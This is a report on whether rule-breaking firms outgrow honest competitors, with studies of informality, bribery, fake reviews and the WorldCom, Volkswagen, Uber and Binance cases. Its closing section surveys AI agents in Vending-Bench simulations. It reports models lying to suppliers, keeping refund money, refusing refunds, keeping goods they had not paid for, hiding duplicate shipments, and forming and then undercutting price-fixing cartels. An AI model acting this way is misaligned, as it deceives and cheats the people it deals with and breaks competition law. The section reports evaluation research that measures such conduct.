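Mexico's labour ministry avoids that problem by picking workplaces for inspection at random. Samaniego de la Parra and Bujanda studied nearly half a million of these inspections. A year after its first inspection, a workplace had 11 per cent fewer registered employees than comparable workplaces that inspectors had not visited, and the gap then settled at 15 per cent. Some informal workers became registered after inspections, but others lost their jobs, and registered staff left for other employers.

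In California, random safety inspections had no visible effect on employment. The results probably differ because a Californian factory could fix a machine once, while a Mexican firm that registers a worker has to pay for that worker's social security every month. A smaller payroll doesn't necessarily mean a smaller market share, but it suggests that many of the Mexican firms had been larger than they could afford to be within the law.

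### Firms that pay bribes

Most research on undetected rule-breaking by established companies is about bribery, and its findings conflict. *The relationship between business integrity and commercial success*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, covers studies from 1995 to 2025. Williams and Martinez-Perez used a survey of 132 countries and found that sales grew faster at firms whose owners thought corruption was necessary to get things done. Pelizzo and colleagues looked at more than 10,000 firms in sub-Saharan Africa and found that bribery made little difference to growth. In a separate tally of ten studies on productivity, seven found harm and three found the opposite.

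U4 concludes that over the long run bribery costs a firm more than it brings in, even if nobody finds out. One reason is that paying one bribe can lead to demands for more. In a survey of about 10,000 firms, 45 per cent said that after they paid one official, another would frequently ask for money for the same service. U4 writes for people who fight corruption and describes the studies favourable to bribery as isolated, so its summary probably leans against bribery. A bigger problem is that simply comparing bribers with non-bribers can mislead in either direction.

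#### Officials ask more of firms that can pay

Suppose an importer would grow by 12 per cent a year if officials left it alone. Officials notice its full warehouse and demand bribes, which slow its growth to 10 per cent. The importer next door is stagnating, so they demand nothing from it. A survey of the two would show the briber growing faster, although the bribes only harmed it. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the growth led to the bribes.

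A firm's performance can affect how much it pays in bribes. Svensson found that more profitable firms in Uganda paid more, and Reinikka and Svensson found that officials there demanded less from firms that could credibly threaten to leave the market. Bai and colleagues found that bribe rates in Vietnam fell as firms grew. Where this happens, slow-growing firms pay the highest rates, which makes bribery look more damaging to growth than it is.

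Fisman and Svensson (2000), in *Are Corruption and Taxation Really Harmful to Growth*, used Ugandan data from 1995 to 1997 to compare firms' growth with the average bribe rate in their industry and location. They used the average, which one firm's good year barely changes, to try to avoid the problem that a firm's growth can affect the bribes it pays. Each extra percentage point in the bribe rate was associated with growth about three percentage points lower, roughly three times the effect of an extra point of tax.

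This method can bias the estimate in either direction. If officials demand larger bribes from whole industries when they boom, some reverse causation remains, and the true harm is larger than the estimate. But the average also reflects other problems in a corrupt industry or town, such as bad roads or an unreliable port, which makes the estimate overstate the harm from bribes.

#### The cost of refusing

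In a much larger study, *Corruption and Firm Growth*, Fisman, Guriev and colleagues (2021) used World Bank interviews with managers of almost 88,000 registered firms in 141 economies between 2006 and 2020. They compared firms only with others in the same industry, region and year, so local conditions such as bad roads are less likely to explain the results. Each additional percentage point in the bribery rate was associated with growth about 0.23 percentage points lower, less than a tenth of the Ugandan figure.

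They also found that firms that reported no bribes grew more slowly than firms that paid modest ones. On average, a bribe-paying firm grew more slowly than one that paid nothing only when its bribes exceeded about 9 per cent of sales, and nearly four in five bribe-payers paid less than that. The whole difference came from countries with above-median corruption, where the sales of non-payers grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly. In the less corrupt countries, refusing to pay did not measurably slow growth.

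Fisman and colleagues are careful to say that this doesn't prove bribes cause growth. Officials may simply ignore firms that are going nowhere, like the stagnant importer. But an ignored firm has little reason to complain about corruption, and the gap was larger among firms that called corruption at least a moderate obstacle. This suggests that officials had blocked some of those that refused to pay. A failing manager might blame corruption for everything, so the researchers also allowed for how much each manager grumbled about electricity, transport and land. (They call this the kvetch index.)

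The likely explanation is that in a corrupt country an official can withhold a building permit with little fear of punishment. A firm that pays the bribe gets its permit but takes on a permanent extra cost, while a firm that refuses can't build. Both do worse than they would with an honest official, but the firm that refuses does worse still.

A lead of 3 percentage points a year is large for a company, but it changes market shares slowly. Under the replicator equation from earlier in the report, bribers who started with a tenth of sales would need about 73 years to reach half. The surveys show no such takeover either. Even in the more corrupt countries, only 20 per cent of firms reported paying bribes. In 37 countries that the World Bank surveyed three times, the share of firms reporting bribes fell by half, though some managers may just have become less willing to admit paying them. The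 surveys also miss firms that closed because they never got their permit, so the true disadvantage of refusing to bribe could be larger than 3 points.

#### More sales and less profit

Among very large companies, extra sales from bribery may not be profitable. According to U4's summary, Healy and Serafeim (2016) studied 480 multinationals and found that those with weaker anti-corruption systems had faster sales growth in high-risk markets, but their return on equity, the profit they earn on their owners' money, fell. This suggests that the bribes cost more than the extra business brought in. However, the study compared safeguards rather than bribes, and a company with poor safeguards may have other failings that hurt its profits. Faster sales growth would still benefit a regional manager on a sales bonus, even as the lower return hurt shareholders. The result also fits badly with the selection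 argument, in which rule-breakers grow because they earn more.

The clearest winners are firms that not only pay for permits but also help write the rules, which gives them less and less need to break the law. Batra, Kaufmann and Stone (2003) found that in countries where insiders could dictate laws and regulations, the insiders' sales grew much faster than those of other firms, but growth across all firms was much lower than elsewhere. U4 treats this as the one setting where corruption is likely to benefit a company.

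### Sellers that buy fake reviews

Researchers can study online sellers more closely because they can track a product's sales from week to week. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into the Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review, and gets the money back through PayPal, sometimes with a few dollars extra. This practice is illegal in the United States. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers this way.

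For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19 after the refund, sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's 8 per cent commission. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in three more customers. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24, a genuine sale earns only $3, and the seller needs nine more customers. Fake reviews are therefore most attractive for products that cost little to make relative to their price. This calculation leaves out any risk of punishment.

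When sellers started recruiting reviewers, new reviews per week roughly doubled, the average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week. Some of this might have happened anyway, because sellers tended to start recruiting when sales were falling, and they cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

To isolate the effect of fake reviews on sales, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought fake reviews just before the purge got no boost from them but were otherwise similar to products whose sellers bought at other times. Products in the second group sold significantly better, so the fake reviews themselves appear to have raised sales.

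The gains from fake reviews on Amazon didn't last. Ratings began to slip within about two weeks, and sales fell once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. New ratings ended up lower than before the campaign, with more one-star reviews, many of which complained about quality. New products gained more at first but then fell back in much the same way, so fake reviews were not just a way for good newcomers to get noticed. Products with fake reviews kept their better position in Amazon's search results for at least two months, even as their sales declined, which must have moved some other seller down the ranking.

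Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews and seems to have chosen them well, but on average it deleted them more than 100 days after they were posted. The typical seller recruited reviewers for six days, so by the time Amazon acted, the extra sales were long over and the seller had the money.

The researchers followed products, but the selection argument is about firms. A typical seller in their data had about eight products on Amazon. A seller that ruins a humidifier's rating can move on to a dental flosser, much as dismissed financial advisers found work at other firms. Each product's gain is brief, but a seller that keeps launching new ones could stay ahead for years, and data on single products would not show it.

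### How long the gains lasted

| Rule-breakers | How they did | Period observed |
|---|---|---|
| Informal firms (La Porta and Shleifer) | Grew half as fast as registered firms | Up to a decade in business |
| Firms paying modest bribes in corrupt countries (Fisman and colleagues) | Grew about 3 points a year faster than non-payers | Two years |
| Firms paying over about 9% of sales in bribes (Fisman and colleagues) | Grew more slowly than non-payers | Two years |
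| Products with fake reviews (He and colleagues) | Sales rose by about a quarter, then fell back | Weeks |

Most informal firms never grew much, and the Brazilian owners who did well tended to register, so their lasting growth came after they stopped breaking the rule. Fake reviews brought growth for only a few weeks. Firms that paid modest bribes in corrupt countries and insiders who control the rules seem most likely to have grown permanently. But the World Bank's surveys ask about sales growth over only two years, and few firms appear in more than one round, so nobody knows whether the bribing firms that grow quickly are still ahead a decade later.

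How long a firm gains from breaking a rule seems to depend on who notices the violation and how they respond. An Amazon customer who receives a bad product writes a one-star review, which hurts the seller within weeks. An inspector can spot an unregistered factory from the street, so its owner has a reason to keep it small. Neither party to a bribe reports the other, as in Shleifer's customs example, and a competitor still waiting for a permit can rarely prove that bribery caused the delay.

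## Four companies that broke rules: WorldCom, Volkswagen, Uber and Binance

Most studies of rule-breaking firms include little about the compliant firms that competed with them. Famous cases help because executives, prosecutors and economists examine large scandals for years, and some of them look at the effects on competitors.

These four cases can't show how often rule-breaking is profitable. Uber and Binance are well known because they became huge, and WorldCom because it collapsed, while a taxi app that ignored licensing law in one city and closed within a year would probably be forgotten. But the cases do show how a violation harms rivals and how a government may later change the rule or lift the punishment, which statistical studies mostly miss.

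### WorldCom

WorldCom was an American telephone and internet company that competed with AT&T and Sprint for long-distance calls. It paid other companies to use their lines, and from 1999 its managers hid part of these fees, first by drawing down reserves set aside for future bills and later by recording the fees as investments, whose cost a company can spread over many years. WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $2.4 billion for 2001 when it had lost about $0.7 billion, according to the SEC complaint quoted in Sidak's *The Failure of Good Intentions*. The fraud became public in June 2002, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy the following month. It later admitted overstating its income by about $9 billion, according to the SEC.

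Sadka (2006), in *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*, explains how false accounts can hurt competitors. Investors expect a company with unusually low costs to cut its prices and win customers. If it doesn't, they become suspicious. Managers who report false costs therefore have to set prices as if the costs were real, and honest rivals have to match those prices.

WorldCom's figures fit this account. In 2001 it reported a gross margin of about 58 per cent, against AT&T's 51 per cent. Between 1999 and 2001 smaller competitors took customers from WorldCom, AT&T and Sprint. AT&T's market share fell from 40.4 to 37.5 per cent, Sprint's from 9.8 to 9.3, and WorldCom's only from 23.7 to 23.5, although a company with its true costs should have been shrinking. The average revenue from a minute of interstate or international calling fell from 14 cents to 10.

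Prices might have fallen anyway. Sidak notes that engineers had learned to send more than 100 channels down a fibre strand that once carried two, so the industry had far more capacity than it needed. Sadka points out that Canadian telephone companies maintained their profit margins in the same years, which suggests that something specific to the United States was squeezing margins at AT&T and Sprint. That could have been WorldCom or the American entrants.

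AT&T's managers made large decisions in response to profits that WorldCom had faked. Its former chief executive, Michael Armstrong, later said AT&T had "looked like it couldn't manage its business as well as WorldCom". He blamed the fraud for cost-cutting, including 20,000 job losses, and for his decision to break up the company. William Esrey, who ran Sprint, said the pressure to match WorldCom had led the industry into foolish investments and unsustainable prices. Both men had to answer to disappointed shareholders, and WorldCom's fraud was a convenient excuse.

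WorldCom also misled its rivals about the size of the market. Its executives claimed for years that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, or roughly a twelvefold increase a year. Researchers at AT&T thought one doubling a year was closer to the truth. But WorldCom carried about 37 per cent of the traffic on the main internet networks, and companies kept their own traffic figures secret, so competitors had reason to trust its claim. Sidak cites industry analysts who concluded that carriers had misallocated a significant part of the $90 billion they spent on long-distance networks. The traffic claim dates from 1996, before the known accounting fraud, and may have begun as an honest mistake.

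Sidak also estimated the harm to other companies from share prices around the day WorldCom confessed. AT&T and Sprint lost $2.5 billion in value and six equipment makers lost $5.3 billion, and he concluded that the fraud had destroyed at least $7.8 billion of shareholder wealth. That total is weakly supported because the equipment makers' combined loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also measures investors' reaction to the news, not what rivals had lost during the fraud. Several telecommunications companies had hired Sidak to analyse the case.

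Sidak suspects that WorldCom may have meant to drive its rivals out of the market. Sadka thinks the managers wanted to enrich themselves and cut prices to avoid being found out, since the low prices hurt WorldCom far more than anyone else. In his rough calculation, WorldCom lost about $49 billion a year by selling too cheaply, its competitors together lost about $500 million, and customers gained about $800 million. He estimated demand from only two years of data and picked a cost figure that reproduced WorldCom's actual loss, so only the broad pattern is reliable enough to use. Even that pattern depends on how firms compete. Sadka finds that the fraudulent firm can gain at its rivals' expense in a market where each firm chooses how much to produce and prices stay above cost.

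A court set WorldCom's penalty at $2.25 billion but let the company settle it with $500 million in cash and 10 million of its new shares. WorldCom left bankruptcy in April 2004 under the name MCI, free of much of its old debt, and kept winning federal contracts. According to Next TV's *FCC Approves Verizon-MCI and SBC-AT&T*, Verizon then bought MCI for about $8 billion, and at almost the same time another telephone company, SBC, bought AT&T for around $16 billion. AT&T, which had kept honest accounts, sold for about twice as much as MCI but also lost its independence.

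The fraud was probably not the main reason for either sale. Meyerson, in *Revenue loss driving telecom merger binge*, attributes both to a court ruling and regulatory decisions that raised the costs of long-distance companies whose revenue was already falling. According to a Brookings article, overinvestment and the economics of long-distance calling would have caused WorldCom to fail even without the fraud.

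#### Other companies with false accounts

WorldCom was an extreme example of a more common pattern. In *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting* (2006), an early version of a 2009 article, Kedia and Philippon studied US companies that corrected their accounts between 1997 and mid-2002 because of irregularities. They compared each one with companies of similar age and initial size in the same industry. While they were misreporting, these companies increased their staff about 4.1 percentage points a year faster than the others and their property and equipment about 4.4 points faster. Afterwards they grew more slowly than the others.

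The misreporting lasted five quarters on average, so the typical company ended up with about 5 per cent more staff than it would otherwise have had, but the growth did not last. This gives some support to the idea that rule-breakers turn their gains into growth. These companies had also been expanding quickly before the false figures began, and Kedia and Philippon think they misreported to keep looking like fast growers. The sample leaves out companies that were never caught, and some of them may have kept what they gained.

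In *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms' Investments*, Beatty, Liao and Yu (2011) studied competitors of Fortune 500 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud. They compared firms in the same narrow industry as the accused company with firms in related industries. During the fraud, the close competitors increased their investment more, and the increase was larger when the fraud was bigger. Their results were weaker for at least three years after those investments. Their executives also bought more of their companies' shares during the fraud, so they seem to have believed the false figures too.

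Beatty and colleagues found the effect only for frauds that involved revenue. False revenue makes a market look bigger than it is, which gives competitors a reason to expand. WorldCom mostly hid costs, which made it look efficient without suggesting there were more customers to win. Its claims about internet traffic may therefore explain its rivals' overbuilding better than its false accounts do, while the accounts better explain the price cuts and lay-offs.

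### Volkswagen

Starting in 2007, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. German prosecutors counted 10.7 million such cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

In October 2014, almost a year before the Volkswagen diesel scandal broke, a journalist reported a research group's emissions findings in a German newspaper, but few readers took an interest. In heise online's *Ten years of the diesel scandal*, he doubts that even the accusation against Volkswagen would have caused a scandal without the threat of an $18 billion fine.

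The prosecutors' penalties give a rough idea of how much Volkswagen gained from the software. In an order that Volkswagen accepted, prosecutors fined it €5 million, the legal maximum, and took another €995 million, or about €93 a car, as the economic benefit of the violation. Volkswagen (2018) told investors that a separate order against its subsidiary Audi, over larger engines, came to €800 million, again including the maximum fine of €5 million.

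The two benefits add up to about €1.8 billion. The scandal cost Volkswagen €32 billion in fines, legal fees and recalls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Volkswagen EVs Outsell Tesla in Europe a Decade After Dieselgate* (2025). The software was therefore a good bet only if the chance of exposure over the eight years was below about 6 per cent. If the true benefit was three times the prosecutors' figure, which is possible because some of the cars could not legally have been sold at all, the threshold is about 17 per cent.

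Someone at Volkswagen may have made a similar calculation. Fortune (2025) reports that French prosecutors cite a 2021 expert report that concluded the company had followed a "cost-benefit" strategy with management's approval. Volkswagen contests the accusation of aggravated fraud. According to DW, a German court convicted four former managers in May 2025 and sent two of them to prison for up to four and a half years.

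Most of the €32 billion was a legal penalty in the broad sense, which includes buyers' legal claims as well as penalties from regulators and courts. Buyers were still collecting a decade later, when Volkswagen settled with Dutch owners in September 2025 after losing five cases in the lower courts (DutchNews.nl, 2025). The company still recovered enough to sell more electric cars in Europe than Tesla.

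#### The damage to other German carmakers

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) found in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on other German carmakers' cars by $2,057 on average, and cut those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6 per cent. Klein and Leffler's model also implies that the whole trade suffers when buyers can't tell who cheats. The drop may be overstated, because the researchers had to measure it against non-German makes, which some buyers who avoided German cars presumably bought instead.

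Daimler, the German company that made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its diesels also had illegal software, though it denied wrongdoing. Some of the buyers who grew suspicious of Mercedes may have been right.

Before the scandal, honest carmakers had to recover the cost of proper exhaust cleaning from buyers, while Volkswagen did not. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) examines the same pressure in a different test, the European Union's rating of cars' carbon emissions. Carmakers had found ways to score far better in the laboratory than on the road. Some of these methods were legal uses of loopholes, so they were not always rule-breaking in the sense used here.

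Reynaert and Sallee simulated how gaming the test affects prices and purchases. Gaming misleads buyers about how much fuel a car will use, but it also saves manufacturers money, and competition leads them to pass much of that saving on as lower prices. Over a wide range of assumptions, buyers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the false information. The people harmed by the pollution lose, as does any carmaker that reports honestly.

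Regulation increases the temptation to cheat. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, a Cato Institute summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that an emissions policy roughly triples what a single carmaker gains by gaming the test when all the others are honest. A stricter limit makes honest compliance more expensive, so a carmaker saves more by cheating. This is the selection argument's first premise in a market where customers have no reason to punish cheating, though the simulations don't cover whether honest carmakers shrink.

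### Uber

Uber never hid its main violation, so the probability of detection, a major factor in the WorldCom and Volkswagen cases, was close to one. It began in San Francisco in 2010 with professional limousine drivers, and within months city and state regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped the word "cab" from its name and kept operating.

At first, Uber was more cautious than some of its rivals. In 2012 two other start-ups, Lyft and Sidecar, began to let people without commercial licences drive passengers in their own cars. In a policy paper of April 2013, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, complained that regulators' failure to act had put Uber at a disadvantage, and announced that Uber would offer the same service wherever regulators had tacitly accepted it. Uber was a large company copying its rule-breaking rivals, as BAT nearly did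 with unlicensed vapes, but enforcement didn't stop Uber.

The law then changed in the companies' favour. In September 2013 California created a new legal category for ride-hailing firms, with lighter requirements than those for taxis, and most other American states passed similar laws within about four years. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use that term for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. Such a company grows quickly in a legal grey area, or in clear breach of the rules, until it has so many customers that banning it would be politically damaging, and then asks those customers to lobby for it.

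This strategy works only if customers want the company to break the rule, as Uber's did because rides were cheap and easy to order. It would not have worked for WorldCom, because investors will not campaign to legalize accounting fraud. Publicity also helps a company like Uber but ruins one like WorldCom. But Uber did hide some things. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that the company had used software called Greyball to show a fake version of the app to officials who were trying to catch its drivers.

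Uber's more cautious rivals did badly, but not only because they were cautious. Hailo, a British app that worked with licensed taxis, withdrew from North America in October 2014, saying that the marketing spending needed to compete made profit almost impossible. Sidecar broke the same rules as Uber, and did so earlier, but closed at the end of 2015. Lyft survived as a distant second. Uber had more money than any of the three. It raised billions of dollars from investors, used them to subsidise fares, and did not report an annual operating profit until 2023. Without that money, Uber might have gained no more from breaking taxi rules than Sidecar did.

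New York taxi owners lost heavily when the price of a medallion, the permit to run a yellow cab, fell from more than $1 million in 2014 to under $200,000 by 2018. This often-cited loss is a poor example of harm from Uber's rule-breaking, because Uber's drivers in New York held licences from the city's taxi commission. Reckless lending had also driven medallion prices far above what a cab's earnings could justify.

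Australia is a better example. Uber started there with drivers who lacked the required licences, and several states later legalised the service. More than 8,000 taxi and hire-car drivers and owners sued over lost income. In 2024 Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million, or about A$34,000 each before legal costs. Compliant firms rarely get any money from a rule-breaking competitor. This payment came roughly a decade after the violation and was under 1 per cent of Uber's revenue that year.

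### Binance and FTX

Binance, founded in 2017, became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange within about a year. It served American customers without registering with the US authorities or running the anti-money-laundering checks required by law. Until 2021, people could open an account with little more than an email address. According to the Department of Justice, its founder, Changpeng Zhao, told staff that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

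In November 2023, six years after its launch, Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its chief executive, Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned, paid $50 million and later served four months in prison. The settlement required Binance to give up $1.35 billion in fees that regulators considered illegal. If those fees had been its whole gain, breaking the rules would have been profitable on average only if the chance of such a penalty was below about 31 per cent.

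Binance probably gained more from its lead in customers than from the fees. Traders prefer an exchange with many other traders, because they can buy and sell quickly at good prices. An exchange that signs up customers faster by skipping identity checks therefore attracts more customers, including those who would have passed the checks. A fine doesn't remove that lead. Binance's share of ordinary cryptocurrency trading fell from more than half at the start of 2023 to about a third that autumn, but much of the fall came before the guilty plea, after Binance ended a zero-fee trading promotion. It was still the largest exchange in 2025.

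Its legal position improved too. The SEC dropped a separate lawsuit against Binance in May 2025, and President Trump pardoned Zhao that October. The White House called the prosecution part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed out that an Abu Dhabi investment firm had invested $2 billion in Binance using a digital currency issued by a Trump family company. Neither decision returned the $4.3 billion, but an exchange considering the same violation now has reason to expect a smaller loss.

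Binance's main American rival, Coinbase, had obtained state licences and signed up customers more slowly. Coinbase had compliance failures too, and in January 2023 it agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York over weak checks on its customers. It remained much smaller than Binance worldwide, but it dominated the American market after Binance agreed to leave the United States, and it joined the S&P 500 in May 2025. A compliant firm may do well in a country that enforces its rules while a rule-breaker leads everywhere else.

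FTX, another large rival founded in 2019, broke a different rule by secretly passing its customers' deposits to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In November 2022, after a news report raised doubts about that firm's finances, Zhao announced that Binance would sell its holdings of a digital token issued by FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and within a week it was bankrupt, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

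Binance's and FTX's violations harmed different people. Binance's weak checks against money laundering mainly hurt outsiders, such as the victims of criminals who moved money through it, so ordinary customers had no reason to leave when they learned of the violations. FTX's violations hurt its own customers, whose withdrawals destroyed the company in days, long before any court had ruled. Binance, which was breaking the law itself, set off the run and gained some of FTX's customers.

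## AI agents competing in simulated markets

AT&T's managers never learned how they would have done against an honest WorldCom, because a real market can't be rerun with a different competitor. In a simulated market, researchers can replace one competitor, run the same year again, and read what each agent wrote before it cheated. But they have to decide in advance how customers react to cheating and whether anyone punishes it, and those decisions can determine who wins.

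### How Vending-Bench works

The best-known of these markets is Vending-Bench, a test run by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent's score is the money it has at the end. It searches the internet for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on factors including the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that misses this payment for more than ten days in a row goes out of business.

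The agent also has to deal with dishonest suppliers, some of whom quote absurd prices or deliver a different product from the one they offered. Honest suppliers bargain hard, and a trusted one may close without warning. Customers can write at any time to demand a refund. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs averages the results of five or six runs for each model.

The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, and Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also quotes the phrase "Do whatever it takes". Neither phrase is an order to cheat, but an agent that follows them literally gains nothing by being honest.

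In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, and each has its own score. For a contest in July 2026, Andon Labs also gave the agents an address for "management". Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that management replied to every complaint that it might or might not act, and never stepped in. An agent in that contest therefore risked almost nothing by cheating a rival, and under Becker's condition nearly any gain would have made cheating worthwhile.

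### What the agents did

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, set a record in February 2026 for running a simulated vending machine business, with an average final balance of $8,017. The previous best was $5,478, by Google's Gemini 3, according to Claude World. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, because "every dollar matters". When it competed against other agents, it agreed with one of them to sell bottled water at $3.

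Opus 4.6 is not the only model that has misbehaved. Soltes and Jung (2026) ran 20 models and recorded refused refunds, invented policies and price-fixing. Andon Labs has also kept a record of such behavior with each new release. Because models often misremember prices, its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

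By this standard, all three models in that post lied to suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

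Only some of the agents' misconduct would make a real company a rule-breaking firm. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States. Inventing a competitor's quote is dishonest, but few buyers would expect it to be prosecuted, and refusing a refund is illegal only if the customer has a right to one. The simulation doesn't distinguish among the three, since each adds to the bank balance.

### Whether misconduct made the money

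The averages for models playing alone don't support the claim, common in press reports, that the best scores come from ruthlessness. The table's balances and most of its descriptions of conduct come from Andon Labs. The exceptions are the descriptions of Opus 4.6, already discussed, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, and Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds.

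| Model | Conduct towards suppliers and customers | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Made up supplier bids | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds | $9,235 |
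| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers, broke a refund promise | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices | $7,524 |

The two models with clean records came first and last. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35 and Grok 4.7 with more than $10,000, a difference in skill much larger than anything misconduct could plausibly explain. Productivity gaps between American factories are also far larger than the cost of obeying most rules. Soltes and Jung's test of 20 models shows how common misconduct is, but it can't isolate how much misconduct earns if the models also differ in skill.

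Comparisons between models from the same company are slightly more informative. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 behaved much better than its predecessors and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the lower earnings mostly to incompetence, so the result is only weak evidence for the selection argument. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. When competing against other agents, it priced Coke well above their prices and wouldn't lower the price when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning".

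Andon Labs then reran Opus 4.8 with less reasoning before each step, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest reasoning setting, the model had filled its working memory with its own reasoning and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. Because the rerun compares the model with itself, it is a proper experiment, and it shows that a change unrelated to honesty could affect the result substantially.

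Opus 4.8's weak negotiation is harder to separate from its honesty than the other failures on the list. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Andon Labs describes this as weak negotiation, but Opus 4.7's methods included lying to suppliers, so Opus 4.8 may have lost some of the money because it was honest.

Lying can win an agent a discount. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked one supplier for a price of $1.00 without success. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. An agent that sold ten sodas a day would save about $1,280 a year this way, or roughly 14 per cent of Opus 5.5's average balance. An honest buyer might have got some of that saving by asking both suppliers for a better price.

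The evidence conflicts on whether models need such lies. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, earned about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, earned even more without lying. Astra costs $810 to run for a simulated year, compared with $104 for Sol. Subtracting those costs shrinks Astra's lead from about $1,090 to $380, which means little because Astra's average is uncertain by more than $1,000 either way. A company choosing on profit alone would therefore have little reason to prefer the honest model or the lying one.

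According to Andon Labs, every one of Opus 5's six games against other agents included a cartel that it had either suggested or agreed to. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding some thirty times and always decided against it. Opus 5.5 also earned less in the version of the game without competitors, $9,235 compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. Giving up cartels can't have caused that drop, because an agent without competitors has nobody to fix prices with. The difference is also smaller than the margin of error of about $2,100 on Opus 5's average.

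Andon Labs could estimate how much an agent gains from misconduct by running the same model many times with an instruction never to lie and many times without it. The experiment would measure that gain only under Vending-Bench's rules, in which suppliers sometimes believe a false quote and management never intervenes.

### Cartels, and the contest the press misread

Of the Vending-Bench tests, only the Arena has agents compete with each other, so only it can test price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports five games in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 finished behind both.

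GPT-5.5 may have gained by staying outside the cartels and charging slightly less. But Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 even when it played alone, so it may have been a poor trader. Five games are too few to tell which explanation is right. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten.

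Such a deal fell apart in the July contest. By Сизов's account, the three agents each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched the new price. Sol complained to management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5.

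Andon Labs notes that Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so even a one-cent discount can win most of the sales. Suppose three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them. At $2.15, each sells 30 and makes a profit of $19.50. If one drops its price to $2.14 and the others don't, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. If a second machine matches it, those two sell 45 each and make $28.80, while the third, which kept to the agreed price of $2.15, makes nothing.

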